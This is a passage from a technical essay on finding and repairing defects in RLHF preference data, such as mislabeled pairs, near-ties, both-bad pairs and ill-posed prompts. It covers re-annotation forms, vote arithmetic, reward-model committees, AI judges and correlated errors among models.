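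A simple majority is the wrong test here, because most annotators can pick a response even when neither response reaches the threshold. If both have an R of −0.5, for example, each gets 27% of the choices and rejection gets 45%. The formula treats the two responses as separate chances to beat the threshold. That assumption is doubtful for near-ties, since someone who rejects "Canberra" is unlikely to accept "The capital is Canberra". Rho and Lee call it tolerable for their setting and say that correlated alternatives would need a richer model. Asking about each response separately avoids the problem and also shows whether the losing response was acceptable.

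Rho and Lee tested the idea only on simulated annotators. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews, and a program added the noise the formula assumes and recorded the winner. The experiment shows that a small reward model can learn a threshold from annotators who follow the formula exactly, which real ones won't. Even with these simulated annotators, the threshold was unreliable. When the reward model picked the best of 32 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, it accepted 210 that the classifier counted as negative. Sampling in two batches of 16 with a stricter cut-off reduced this to 63.

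The method also depends on keeping the rejections. If a developer discards half of them, every R rises by ln 2 (0.69), and responses slightly below the threshold start to count as acceptable. Discarding them all removes the threshold. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with a dataset of over 40,000 pairs from Nvidia. Their annotators could answer "Neither response is valid", and the researchers removed any pair that received this answer even once. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but a model trained on the remaining pairs can't learn from them where the threshold lies.

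### The order of the checks

Four questions, in this order, separate the defects:

1. Can someone answer the prompt as written?
2. Is either response acceptable?
3. Is the difference between the responses large enough to matter?
4. Does the label point to the better response?

The order matters because answering "no" to one question makes the later ones pointless or misleading. If the request is unclear, there is no standard for an acceptable response. If both responses fail, the label only determines which failure the model learns to favour. If the responses are about equally good, a reviewer who disagrees with the label has not found an error, because the reviewer's own choice may also be nearly random. A reviewer who starts by asking "Do I agree with this label?" will count many pairs of all three kinds as mislabeled.

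The annotators who checked *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a remembered preference should affect an answer, worked in a similar order. They judged whether each request was natural and answerable, and later selected all the acceptable replies, without seeing the original labels. They agreed less about the replies than about the requests. At least one of the two annotators found no acceptable reply in 46 of the 400 situations, but they agreed on this in only 20 of those.

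If a prompt is vague, the next question is whether either response points out what is missing, because a response that asks for the missing information may be a good one. Similarly, under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators should skip a request to summarise an attached file if the text isn't in the conversation, but should generally prefer the response that addresses the problem if a question is ambiguous or has a false premise. If either response points out what is missing, the pair should go on to the acceptability check. The prompt is ill-posed for this pair only if both responses guess.

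### Wording for a re-annotation form

A form could put the checks to annotators like this:

| What the annotator sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Could a careful person answer this as written? | Yes; yes, but it has several reasonable readings; no, something essential is missing |
| Prompt and responses, if the answer was no | Does either response point out what is missing? | A; B; both; neither |
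| Each response in turn | If you had sent this prompt, would you accept this response? | Yes; no (false, off the point, harmful or incomplete); I can't check |
| Both responses | Which is better, and by how much? | A much better; A slightly better; about the same; B slightly better; B much better |
| Both responses | What decided it? | One sentence |

Annotators read the prompt alone first, because a fluent response can make one guess at the prompt's meaning look like the obvious reading. They never see the recorded label, so they aren't tempted to defend or attack it. The developer then compares their choices with the label to determine whether it is reversed.

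The 2026 guideline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* usefully distinguishes two good responses from two bad ones. Annotators use "Tie" when both are of "comparably high quality" and any differences are minor or stylistic, and they may not use it when both are poor. They use "Both Fail" when neither response adequately addresses the request, or when both have errors serious enough to make them unsuitable. The guideline also lists critical errors that usually outweigh a response's other merits, all of them fabrications, such as invented quotations, references, studies or statistics. If both responses contain one, "Both Fail" is appropriate.

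A pair of passable but unremarkable responses fits neither label's definition, and an annotator who chooses "Both Fail" can't record which response is less bad. Asking about acceptability and preference separately solves both problems. Even with the guideline's careful wording, the three assessors who used it reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.142, and they differed most in how often they chose "Both Fail".

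Other forms combine answers that someone repairing the data needs to keep separate. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Both bad / cannot judge", which covers both pairs of bad responses and ill-posed prompts. The AI judge in *Back to Blackwell* (2026) gives a pair of about equally good responses the same score as a pair of about equally bad ones. This matters little when comparing models, because neither model has won in either case, but repairing the data requires knowing whether the responses are worth keeping.

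The HelpSteer3 form has no tie option, and annotators who consider two responses tied are instructed to slightly prefer the shorter one. If they all follow this rule, a near-tie produces unanimous votes for the shorter response and looks like a small but real difference. Because the rule always favors the shorter response, the effect adds up across pairs.

But there are good arguments against offering ties. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend a forced choice because ties make the analysis harder. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. Agreement (kappa) was 0.498 with a forced choice. When workers could also call the pages equivalent, they did so in 39% of judgments, and agreement fell to 0.253.

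Ties were also often inconsistent with each other. Among sets of three pages in which the worker panel tied at least two pairs, only 32% had all three pairs tied. That makes sense if a tie means "I can't see a difference", because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. A developer therefore can't safely infer that two responses are tied because each ties with a third.

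These results favour a forced choice for ranking pages or models, but when a reviewer is diagnosing a bad pair, a forced choice hides near-ties. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of systems that clean up speech recordings, includes a "No preference" answer to separate recordings that sound equally good from recordings that people disagree about, although the relevant international standard advises against including one.

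### Reading repeated votes

Once a pair has passed the checks on the prompt and the responses, repeated votes help to separate a wrong label from a near-tie. Suppose that annotators reject a wrong label 90% of the time and split evenly on a near-tie, and that they vote independently. The chance that exactly four out of five vote against the label is

- 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328 if the label is wrong
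- 5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.156 if the pair is a near-tie

Four votes out of five against the label therefore favour a wrong label by about 2 to 1. For five out of five, the chances are 0.590 and 0.031, so the odds rise to about 19 to 1. Each vote against the label multiplies the odds by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each vote for it multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). The odds change so much between four votes and five because one vote for the label cancels nearly three against it.

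Multiplying each of these ratios by the prior odds gives the final odds. The prior odds reflect how common wrong labels and near-ties were before anyone voted. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, offers a rough guide to how common near-ties are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that 11.4% of votes were ties in the median pairing of models there. The table assumes that 11% of pairs are near-ties, 5% have wrong labels and 84% have correct labels. It also assumes that annotators reject those correct labels 10% of the time.

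| Votes against the label | Wrong label compared with near-tie | Probability of a wrong label | Probability of a near-tie | Probability of a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 19 to 1 | 90% | 10% | under 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.1 to 1 | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 to 4.3 | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 to 39 | under 1% | 36% | 64% |

On these assumptions, flipping every label that four out of five annotators reject would be wrong slightly more often than right. Rejection by only three of the five is very weak evidence of an error. The votes are even weaker evidence when the two responses come from similar models, because near-ties are more common. In the closest pairings on Chatbot Arena, the median share of ties was 21.1%. If we raise the share of near-ties to 21% and reduce the share of correct labels to match, a label rejected by four out of five annotators has only a 33% chance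 of being wrong, though one rejected by all five still has an 82% chance.

The prior should describe the pairs that people are re-annotating. If a reward model flagged those pairs, wrong labels will be more common among them than in the whole dataset, and a small sample checked by hand will estimate the prior better than any published figure.

The weakest assumption is that the votes are independent. Annotators who all prefer longer answers can vote unanimously on a near-tie, and five runs of one AI judge provide much less evidence than votes from five people.

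The arithmetic also requires every vote, and some datasets discard the dissenting ones. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three that agreed most. Votes of 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2 would become three votes of 2, so a contested pair would look unanimous. Their reported kappa of 0.89 describes the data after this trimming, so it doesn't measure how much the original annotators agreed.

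### When the votes split evenly

An even split in the votes can't distinguish a near-tie from a divided pair. On a near-tie, each annotator in effect chooses at random. On an evenly divided pair, half of all possible annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, so an annotator drawn at random has a 50% chance of choosing either. Any particular vote count is therefore equally likely in both cases, and adding more annotators doesn't help if each votes only once.

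A tie differs from firm disagreement in how strongly each person prefers one response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a tie as shared indifference rather than noise, because people can value two options equally. Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish the two cases.

One way to tell defects apart is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses written with and without personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 73.9% of cases where they had called one response "much better", but in only 58.6% of cases where they had called it "slightly better". The second figure comes from only 29 cases, too few to rule out random choice.

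Suppose people with firm preferences repeat their choices 74% of the time, and people judging a near-tie repeat theirs 50% of the time. Each repeated choice then multiplies the odds of a divided pair by about 1.5, and each changed choice roughly halves them. If five annotators all repeat their choices, the odds favour a divided pair by about 7 to 1. Habits can spoil this test, because someone who always settles ties by choosing the shorter response will also be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every item would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset.

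The same figures can check the 90% used in the vote arithmetic. An annotator who picks the favoured response with probability p each time makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 73.9% gives a p of about 85%. With 85% in place of 90%, five votes out of five favour a wrong label by 14 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and four out of five by 2.5 to 1. Annotators should vote more consistently on plain factual errors than on these questions of personal taste.

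Strength of preference is easier to collect, because annotators can give it when they first label the pair. Slight preferences in both directions suggest a near-tie, while strong ones in both directions suggest a divided pair. Zhang and colleagues used strength this way to pick out their most divided pairs. But annotators use strength scales differently. In HelpSteer3, the votes from one annotation company clustered around "better" in each direction, while those from another clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, though the prompts differed too. A developer should therefore compare strengths within one group of annotators.

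Written reasons can also expose plain mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, with the names removed. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

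In one item, annotators judged whether a newspaper insert that might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and later rejected it. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors by this definition. With those errors removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes.

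Reasons such as "it explains the steps" and "it gets to the point" suggest a divided pair, while "I misread the question" suggests an error. On a near-tie, people tend to have little to write, although some will invent a reason because they are asked for one. Each annotator in the study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so it makes sense to reserve the second round for pairs that are still unresolved after the votes.

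### What each defect should look like

| Defect | Can someone answer the prompt? | Acceptable responses | Strength of preference | Votes against the label | Same person asked again | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled pair | Yes | Usually the rejected one, sometimes both | Clear, in one direction | Nearly all | Same choice | A fault in the chosen response |
| Ill-posed prompt | No, and neither response points this out | No standard to judge by | Any | Around half | Often changes | Guesses about what the user meant |
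| Both-bad pair | Yes | Neither | Any | Any number | Either | Faults in both responses |
| Near-tie | Yes | Usually both | None or slight | Around half | Often changes | Trivial or missing |
| Divided pair | Yes, perhaps with several readings | Usually both | Strong, in both directions | Often around half | Same choice | Different priorities |

Four invented pairs show how the checks work. In each, five annotators fill in the form.

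A user asks for an English translation of "Der Zug fährt um halb acht". Response A is "The train leaves at 7:30", response B is "The train leaves at 8:30", and the label favours B. The prompt is clear, A is acceptable, and B's error could make someone miss a train. All five annotators call A much better, and those who know German explain that "halb acht" means half past seven, so the pair is mislabeled.

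A user writes "Can you shorten the second paragraph?" but includes no text. Response A shortens an imaginary paragraph about climate policy, response B shortens an imaginary one about marketing, and the label favours A. Three annotators prefer B, but their votes don't affect the diagnosis. The prompt is ill-posed because nobody can answer it as written and neither response points out the problem. If B had asked the user to paste the text, the pair would have passed the prompt check, and the label would have been wrong because B would have been the only acceptable response.

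A user asks how many moons Mars has and what they are called. Response A lists one, Phobos, and Response B lists three, Phobos, Deimos and Titan. The label favours A, but four of the five annotators prefer B because it names both of the real moons. All five had already marked both responses as unacceptable, so this is a both-bad pair. Someone who looked only at the votes might flip the label, which would train the model to add Titan, a moon of Saturn.

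A user wants one line for their boss's birthday card. Response A is "Happy birthday! Wishing you a great year ahead", response B is "Happy birthday! Hope the year ahead is a great one", and the label favours A. All five annotators find both responses acceptable. Three slightly prefer B and two slightly prefer A, but three of the five change their minds a week later, which points to a near-tie. If B were a joke about the boss's age, the votes might still be three to two, but strong preferences that people repeat a week later, with reasons such as "it's funny" and "I'd never send this to my boss", would make it a divided pair.

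## Finding suspect pairs with reward models and AI judges

Few developers can afford to have people fill in such a form for every pair. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote an estimate of $0.67 per human preference judgment. At that price, one more opinion on each of HH's roughly 160,000 training pairs would cost about $107,000, and five would cost more than $500,000. Even five votes measure a pair's true split of opinion only roughly. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that measuring it to within 10 percentage points can take 97 votes. Developers therefore compute cheap signals for every pair and have people review only the suspicious pairs.

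### Preference strength

The signal that most later work builds on is preference strength, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Secrets of RLHF*. They computed it for HH in three steps:

1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different random order for each model.
2. For every pair, compute each model's margin, m₁ to m₁₀.
3. Take the mean of the ten margins, μ, and their standard deviation, σ.

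The mean margin across the models is the preference strength, and the standard deviation shows how much the models disagree. Both should be calculated from margins rather than raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the scores ten reward models trained on the same data gave to the same response had a variance of 3 to 14. Part of that variance may come from some models scoring every response to a prompt higher than others do, which doesn't affect the margin.

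Three pairs from HH show how widely the mean margin can vary. In the first, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean margin is −5.86, and the label is almost certainly wrong. In the second, a user wants a running routine. One response asks what kind of running, the other asks what kind of program, and the mean margin is 0.0027. In the third, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and the mean margin is 9.16.

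About 25% of HH's training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels. To check the measure, Wang and colleagues sorted separate validation pairs by preference strength and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

The check is encouraging, but GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that five in six of the weakest labels were wrong. The check also used pairs that the reward models had not trained on. Training moves a model's scores towards the recorded labels, which can hide errors in the training pairs. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with models trained on the other four.

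A strongly negative mean margin suggests a wrong label, but it can also come from a labeler with unusual tastes, or from a pair of bad responses where the models prefer the one the labeler rejected. A mean near zero fits a near-tie, two bad responses or an ill-posed prompt equally well. The standard deviation adds some information, because it distinguishes ten margins near zero from five positive and five negative margins that cancel out. But Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation is higher when the mean is strongly negative or strongly positive, so it is only informative when compared across pairs with similar means.

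The sign of the margin matters too. Lin and colleagues ranked HH pairs by the size of one reward model's margin, ignoring its sign. GPT-4 then judged 512 of these pairs 12 times each. In the fifth with the smallest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with fewer than half of the labels. In the fifth with the largest margins, it gave the same verdict every time on more than half of pairs and agreed with 83% of the labels. The size of the margin therefore detects near-ties reasonably well. But GPT-4 still disagreed with 17% of the labels in the top fifth, and a filter that keeps pairs with large margins would keep all of those.

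### Votes from a committee of outside models

Reward models trained on other data are less likely to have learned a dataset's particular mistakes. Yeh and Li tried two voting rules with a committee of six public reward models. One flags a pair if more than half of the models score the rejected response higher, and the other only if all six do. A vote ignores the size of each gap, so a unanimous vote against a label can come from six tiny differences. The vote is most useful alongside the score margin.

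Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions, and a request for product descriptions with no product data. On these pairs, a low vote reflects a generic or invented response more than a labeling mistake.

Yeh and Li also compared the committee with a single GPT-4o judge on HH. The two differed mostly on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, including pairs in which both were harmful. GPT-4o had to choose one response, so it had about an even chance of agreeing with the label and keeping the pair. They argue that the committee was more likely to remove such a pair because its votes were mixed.

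Mixed votes can't be the whole explanation. If six models voted at random, four or more would oppose the label only 34% of the time (22 of 64 possible outcomes), so the majority rule would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o did. The models probably leaned against the recorded labels for some shared reason. A developer looking for pairs with two bad responses would do better to flag pairs on which the models split, because random votes would put two to four models on each side 78% of the time.

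### Comparisons and scores from an AI judge

When two responses are close in quality, an AI judge that compares them directly tends to pick different winners from run to run, while one that scores them separately tends to give them the same score even when one is better.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had an AI judge compare each of 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's usual one, and the share was above 20% for 28% of the questions. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

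A judge can change its verdict on the same pair between runs even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran fixed versions of four judges ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% overall. That doesn't make Haiku the better detector of suspect pairs, because a judge can consistently favor one response for a difference that doesn't matter.

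Swapping the order of the responses causes even more trouble. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best did so 24.4% of the time.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this inconsistency. If two responses differ in score by d, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts also differ by d. The verdicts are about equally likely when d is close to zero, so a change of verdict is strong evidence of an error only when d is large. They had judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset,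 consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs.

A developer can choose a judge by testing it on pairs with an obvious winner, then treat verdicts that change with the order of the responses as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of a near-tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on search passages of known relevance. One judge, Gemma, changed its verdict with the order in 43.7% of pairs, even though one passage was better. It picked the worse passage in both orders only 5.9% of the time, so its stable verdicts were far more trustworthy. Its stated confidence was no help in spotting errors, averaging 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong.

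Scoring each response separately avoids order effects, but the scores are often too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. About 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties, against 16% in the reference labels. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores were equal but the reference labels had a winner, GPT-5's direct comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time.

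This seems to contradict *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which found that choices between responses with nearly equal scores were often unstable. The results probably differ because they cover different pairs. Landesberg's accuracy figure excludes pairs labeled as ties in the reference data, and accuracy rose from 66% on the smallest reference gaps to 94% on the largest. One response can be better even when the scores are equal, so a developer should have the judge compare the two directly, several times and in both orders, before calling the pair a near-tie.

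Unlike comparisons, scores can show whether both responses are poor. Lee, Kim and colleagues plot each prompt by the average and variance of its responses' scores. When the variance is low, a high average suggests two good responses and a low average suggests two bad ones. The scores need a fixed scale, though, so they should come from an AI judge with written criteria and not from an ordinary reward model.

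The map also flags labels that conflict with the scores. One prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings, asks for only a short answer naming who sings a song in a film. The correct reply, "LaVern Baker", received 2.75, while a reply that began with "Cher" and went on to unrelated questions received 3.25. Lee, Kim and colleagues found this example by comparing the ratings with each response's similarity to a reference answer.

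Their measure of conflict, cosine similarity, works less well for pairs. Ratings of 8 and 9 have a cosine similarity of 0.993 with ratings of 9 and 8, even though the order is reversed. For a single pair, checking whether the order matches is simpler and safer.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A model that on average gives each token, or piece of a word, a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. Yeh and Li tested a measure called Instruction Following Difficulty, or IFD:

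IFD(x, y) = perplexity of y given x / perplexity of y alone

Suppose a response has a perplexity of 12 on its own and 6 after the prompt. The ratio is 0.5, so the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio above 1 means the prompt doesn't help predict the response. The response may be irrelevant, or the prompt may contain too little information to favour any response.

A very low ratio, by contrast, means that the prompt makes the response easy to predict. Yeh and Li removed some pairs with such responses because the model had little left to learn from them. They also tried flagging pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratios.

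None of these versions checks facts, so perplexity is a poor detector of wrong labels. "12" and "15" are both natural replies to a question about 15% of 80, though only "12" is correct. Perplexity can also flag a good reply to a bad prompt. "Could you tell me more?" may be the right answer to "Which one should I take?", but its ratio will be near 1 because it fits almost any prompt.

### Influence functions and training dynamics

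An influence function estimates what would happen to a model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs if one training pair counted slightly more. The estimate for pair i is

influence(i) = −g_val · H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, g_val is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Training on pair i moves the model's parameters against gᵢ. If gᵢ and g_val point in opposite directions, that move raises the loss on the trusted pairs. The influence is then usually positive, which marks the pair as harmful.

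Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 HH pairs after changing 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In their trusted pairs, the better response was short. Influence functions found the changed labels with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other ranking methods, including the reward model's own confidence. For labels changed to favour flattery, the AUROC was 0.71.

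They then applied the method to the original HH labels and had people check the results. Of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence, 47 were mislabeled, 15 were ties and 38 had correct labels. In a random 100, the figures were 13, 18 and 69. The method found wrong labels at more than three times the rate in the random sample, but a person still has to check each flagged pair.

Fifty trusted pairs were enough to detect the changed labels, but they have to resemble the training data. Using HelpSteer2 pairs to check HH lowered the AUROC to 0.62. Computing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11 hours.

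*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) reports weaker results. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence improved a small reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The dataset of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries left out the original posts, which the model needed to score summaries for accuracy. A method that uses less compute because it ignores the curvature of the loss did no better than chance at finding harmful pairs.

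How a pair's margin changes during training (its training dynamics) can also help diagnose it. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained models on different regions of their map. When the responses were similar and high-quality, the model at first ordered many pairs wrongly, but its accuracy and margins rose steadily. When they were similar and low-quality, accuracy and margins barely improved. When they were clearly unequal, accuracy was high from the start. A margin that stays flat may therefore mean that both responses are bad. But these results are averages over whole regions, and the experiment did not test whether the pattern identifies individual bad pairs.

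### Errors that models share

A committee is only as good as the independence of its members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a committee of k judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families compared 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, and r was 0.44, which makes the committee worth about two independent votes. The best single judge got 95.5% right and the majority of all nine got 92.7%. On a different task, judging how two sentences relate, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

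With the same correlation, the eight reward models that voted on HH would count as about two independent votes. If each independent vote against a label multiplies the odds of a wrong label versus a near-tie by 1.8, eight would multiply them by 110, but two by only about 3. This estimate is rough because Kohli measured prompted judges, and reward models may be more or less correlated.

Adding more versions of one model helps least. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's data, mixing families helped less, and the three most correlated pairs of judges on the sentence task each combined judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share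 more of their errors, so picking the top models on a leaderboard doesn't guarantee varied judgments.

Running one judge repeatedly shows where its verdict varies, but can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model were nearly identical. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes building small sets of trusted pairs by flipping a label only when three language models all judged it wrong. Requiring unanimity prevents many false alarms, but three models with the same bias can still agree on a bad correction.

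Reward models trained on the suspect data also learn its systematic mistakes. A random wrong label conflicts with similar pairs, so it tends to get a low margin. But if labelers often choose a longer but worse response, the model learns that length is good. It then gives those wrong labels clearly positive margins and may flag correct labels that favour a short response. This probably explains why the reward model's own confidence did poorly in Min and colleagues' test, and why a trusted set of short responses did better.

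No automatic method will catch every shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that errors consistent with each other leave no contradiction to detect.

### Why the cleaning judge should not grade the result

Suppose an AI judge overrates confident answers. It removes pairs whose labels favour a cautious response, and a model trained on the rest becomes more confident. If the same judge then grades that model, it reports an improvement whether or not the answers are better.

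Yeh and Li's benchmark is partly open to this objection, because GPT-4o cleaned the data in two of their 13 methods and graded the models from all 13. They also used a reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning, and compared GPT-4o's grades with human judgments on 50 prompts. But the human comparison used a model trained on committee-cleaned data, so it didn't test GPT-4o's grades for models trained on data it had cleaned.

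Whether cleaning seemed to help sometimes depended on the grader. After GPT-4o relabeled a safety dataset, it judged the new model at least as good as the original on 62.5% of prompts, while the average score from the separate reward model fell from 6.3 to 5.7. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o favoured its own cleaning, because the 62.5% counts ties as successes and similar gaps appeared with methods that didn't use GPT-4o for cleaning.

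Using a different model as grader helps, unless it shares the first model's biases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour responses from related models even when people rate the responses as equally good. Kohli similarly avoided a newer version of RewardBench because some of its "correct" answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. The safest final test is a set of human judgments that weren't used to clean the data.

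You also need human labels to measure how well the detector works. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, their benchmark can't show how many bad pairs each method missed or how many good pairs it flagged.

### From signals to human review

We can combine the signals into a rule for which pairs people should see and what to ask them. Each pair goes to the first row that fits.

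| What the signals show | Likely explanation | What reviewers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge finds something essential missing from the prompt, or IFD is near or above 1 for both responses | Ill-posed prompt | Read the prompt alone, then check whether either response points out the problem |
| Both responses get low separate scores | Both-bad pair | Judge whether each response is acceptable |
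| The margin is strongly negative, nearly all committee models oppose the label, and the judge opposes it in both orders | Mislabeled pair | Have five people compare the responses without seeing the label |
| The margin is near zero, the committee is split, or the judge's verdict changes | Near-tie or divided pair | Collect several votes with a tie option and strength of preference |
| The signals clearly contradict each other | Unusual taste or a model bias | Compare the responses and write down the reason |
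| None of these | Probably a sound pair | Check a random sample |

The order follows the questions on the re-annotation form. In the pair about the moons of Mars, for example, reward models might well prefer the longer list, which would make the pair look mislabeled. If both responses scored low, the pair would go to the acceptability check first.

The cut-offs for "near zero" and "low" have to come from the dataset. Checking a few hundred pairs by hand can show where reviewers start to reject labels. A fixed percentage is riskier, because flagging the lowest 20% of margins flags 20% of the pairs even in a dataset with no errors.

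The random sample in the last row is the only check on mistakes that all the models share. If reviewers find 10 bad labels in 200 unflagged pairs, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. Among 80,000 unflagged pairs, that would mean about 4,000 bad labels.

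## Ill-posed prompts: drop, rewrite or add context

A reviewer who reads a suspect prompt on its own may find that it contains no request, refers to material the user never supplied, or has several sensible readings. The developer should drop a prompt that contains no request. If material is missing, someone has to supply it and generate new responses. A prompt with several sensible readings needs added context, unless the developer keeps it to teach the model to ask a clarifying question.

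### Why no label can be correct

Suppose two replies to the empty prompt "Hello" are "Hi! How can I help?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" Both serve the user equally well, so either label records a difference that doesn't exist. If one reply were rude, the pair would have a correct label even though the prompt is empty.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) quotes an UltraFeedback prompt that is missing material: "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The user was presumably looking at a picture or a passage that isn't in the record. One response gives 2 cm and the other 2.5 cm. One of them may be right, but no annotator can know which, so any label rewards an invented measurement.

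People can answer an underspecified prompt, but the best answer depends on what the user meant. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a transformer?" If response a explains the neural network and response b explains the electrical device, either label is right for some users and wrong for others.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, for a reason that Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, express formally. In their model, the Bradley-Terry rule applies once the user's intent i is fixed, and the score u(i, y) is the value of response y to someone with that intent. Annotators see only the prompt x. They first infer an intent, with probability p(i | x), and then compare the responses as if that intent were the user's. The expected share of votes for a is therefore

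Σ p(i | x) σ(u(i, a) − u(i, b)), summed over the possible intents

Suppose 70% of annotators think of the neural network, and each picks the response that fits their reading 95% of the time. Response a gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68% of the votes. A thousand votes would be enough to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points, but the share mostly reflects how many annotators thought of neural networks. At an electricity company, where perhaps 20% would think of them, the same response would get 23% of the votes, and the majority label would flip.

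A reward model fitted to the 68% learns a margin of 0.75. The correct margin is 2.9 for users who meant the network and −2.9 for users who meant the device, so 0.75 is wrong for both groups. Extra votes on the needle question measure which length sounds more plausible, and on "Hello" they measure habits such as picking the shorter reply.

Added context also helps when annotators are divided, as on the San Diego pair, because they can then judge by the user's tastes instead of their own.

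### Supplying what the prompt lacks

Dropping empty prompts loses little useful data, and simple rules can find many of them. *WildReward* (2026), a paper on reward models trained on real conversations with chatbots, lists rules that remove questions such as "Who are you?", requests that rely on a missing document, and any query under five words. The word limit is crude because it would remove "Who wrote Hamlet?", which has a clear answer, and keep "Which one should I take?", which can't be answered without context.

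Prompts with missing material are often worth repairing because users want the task done. If the prompt is "Write descriptions for these products" but it lists no products, a developer can add a tent and a camping stove, with their weights and prices, and generate two new responses.

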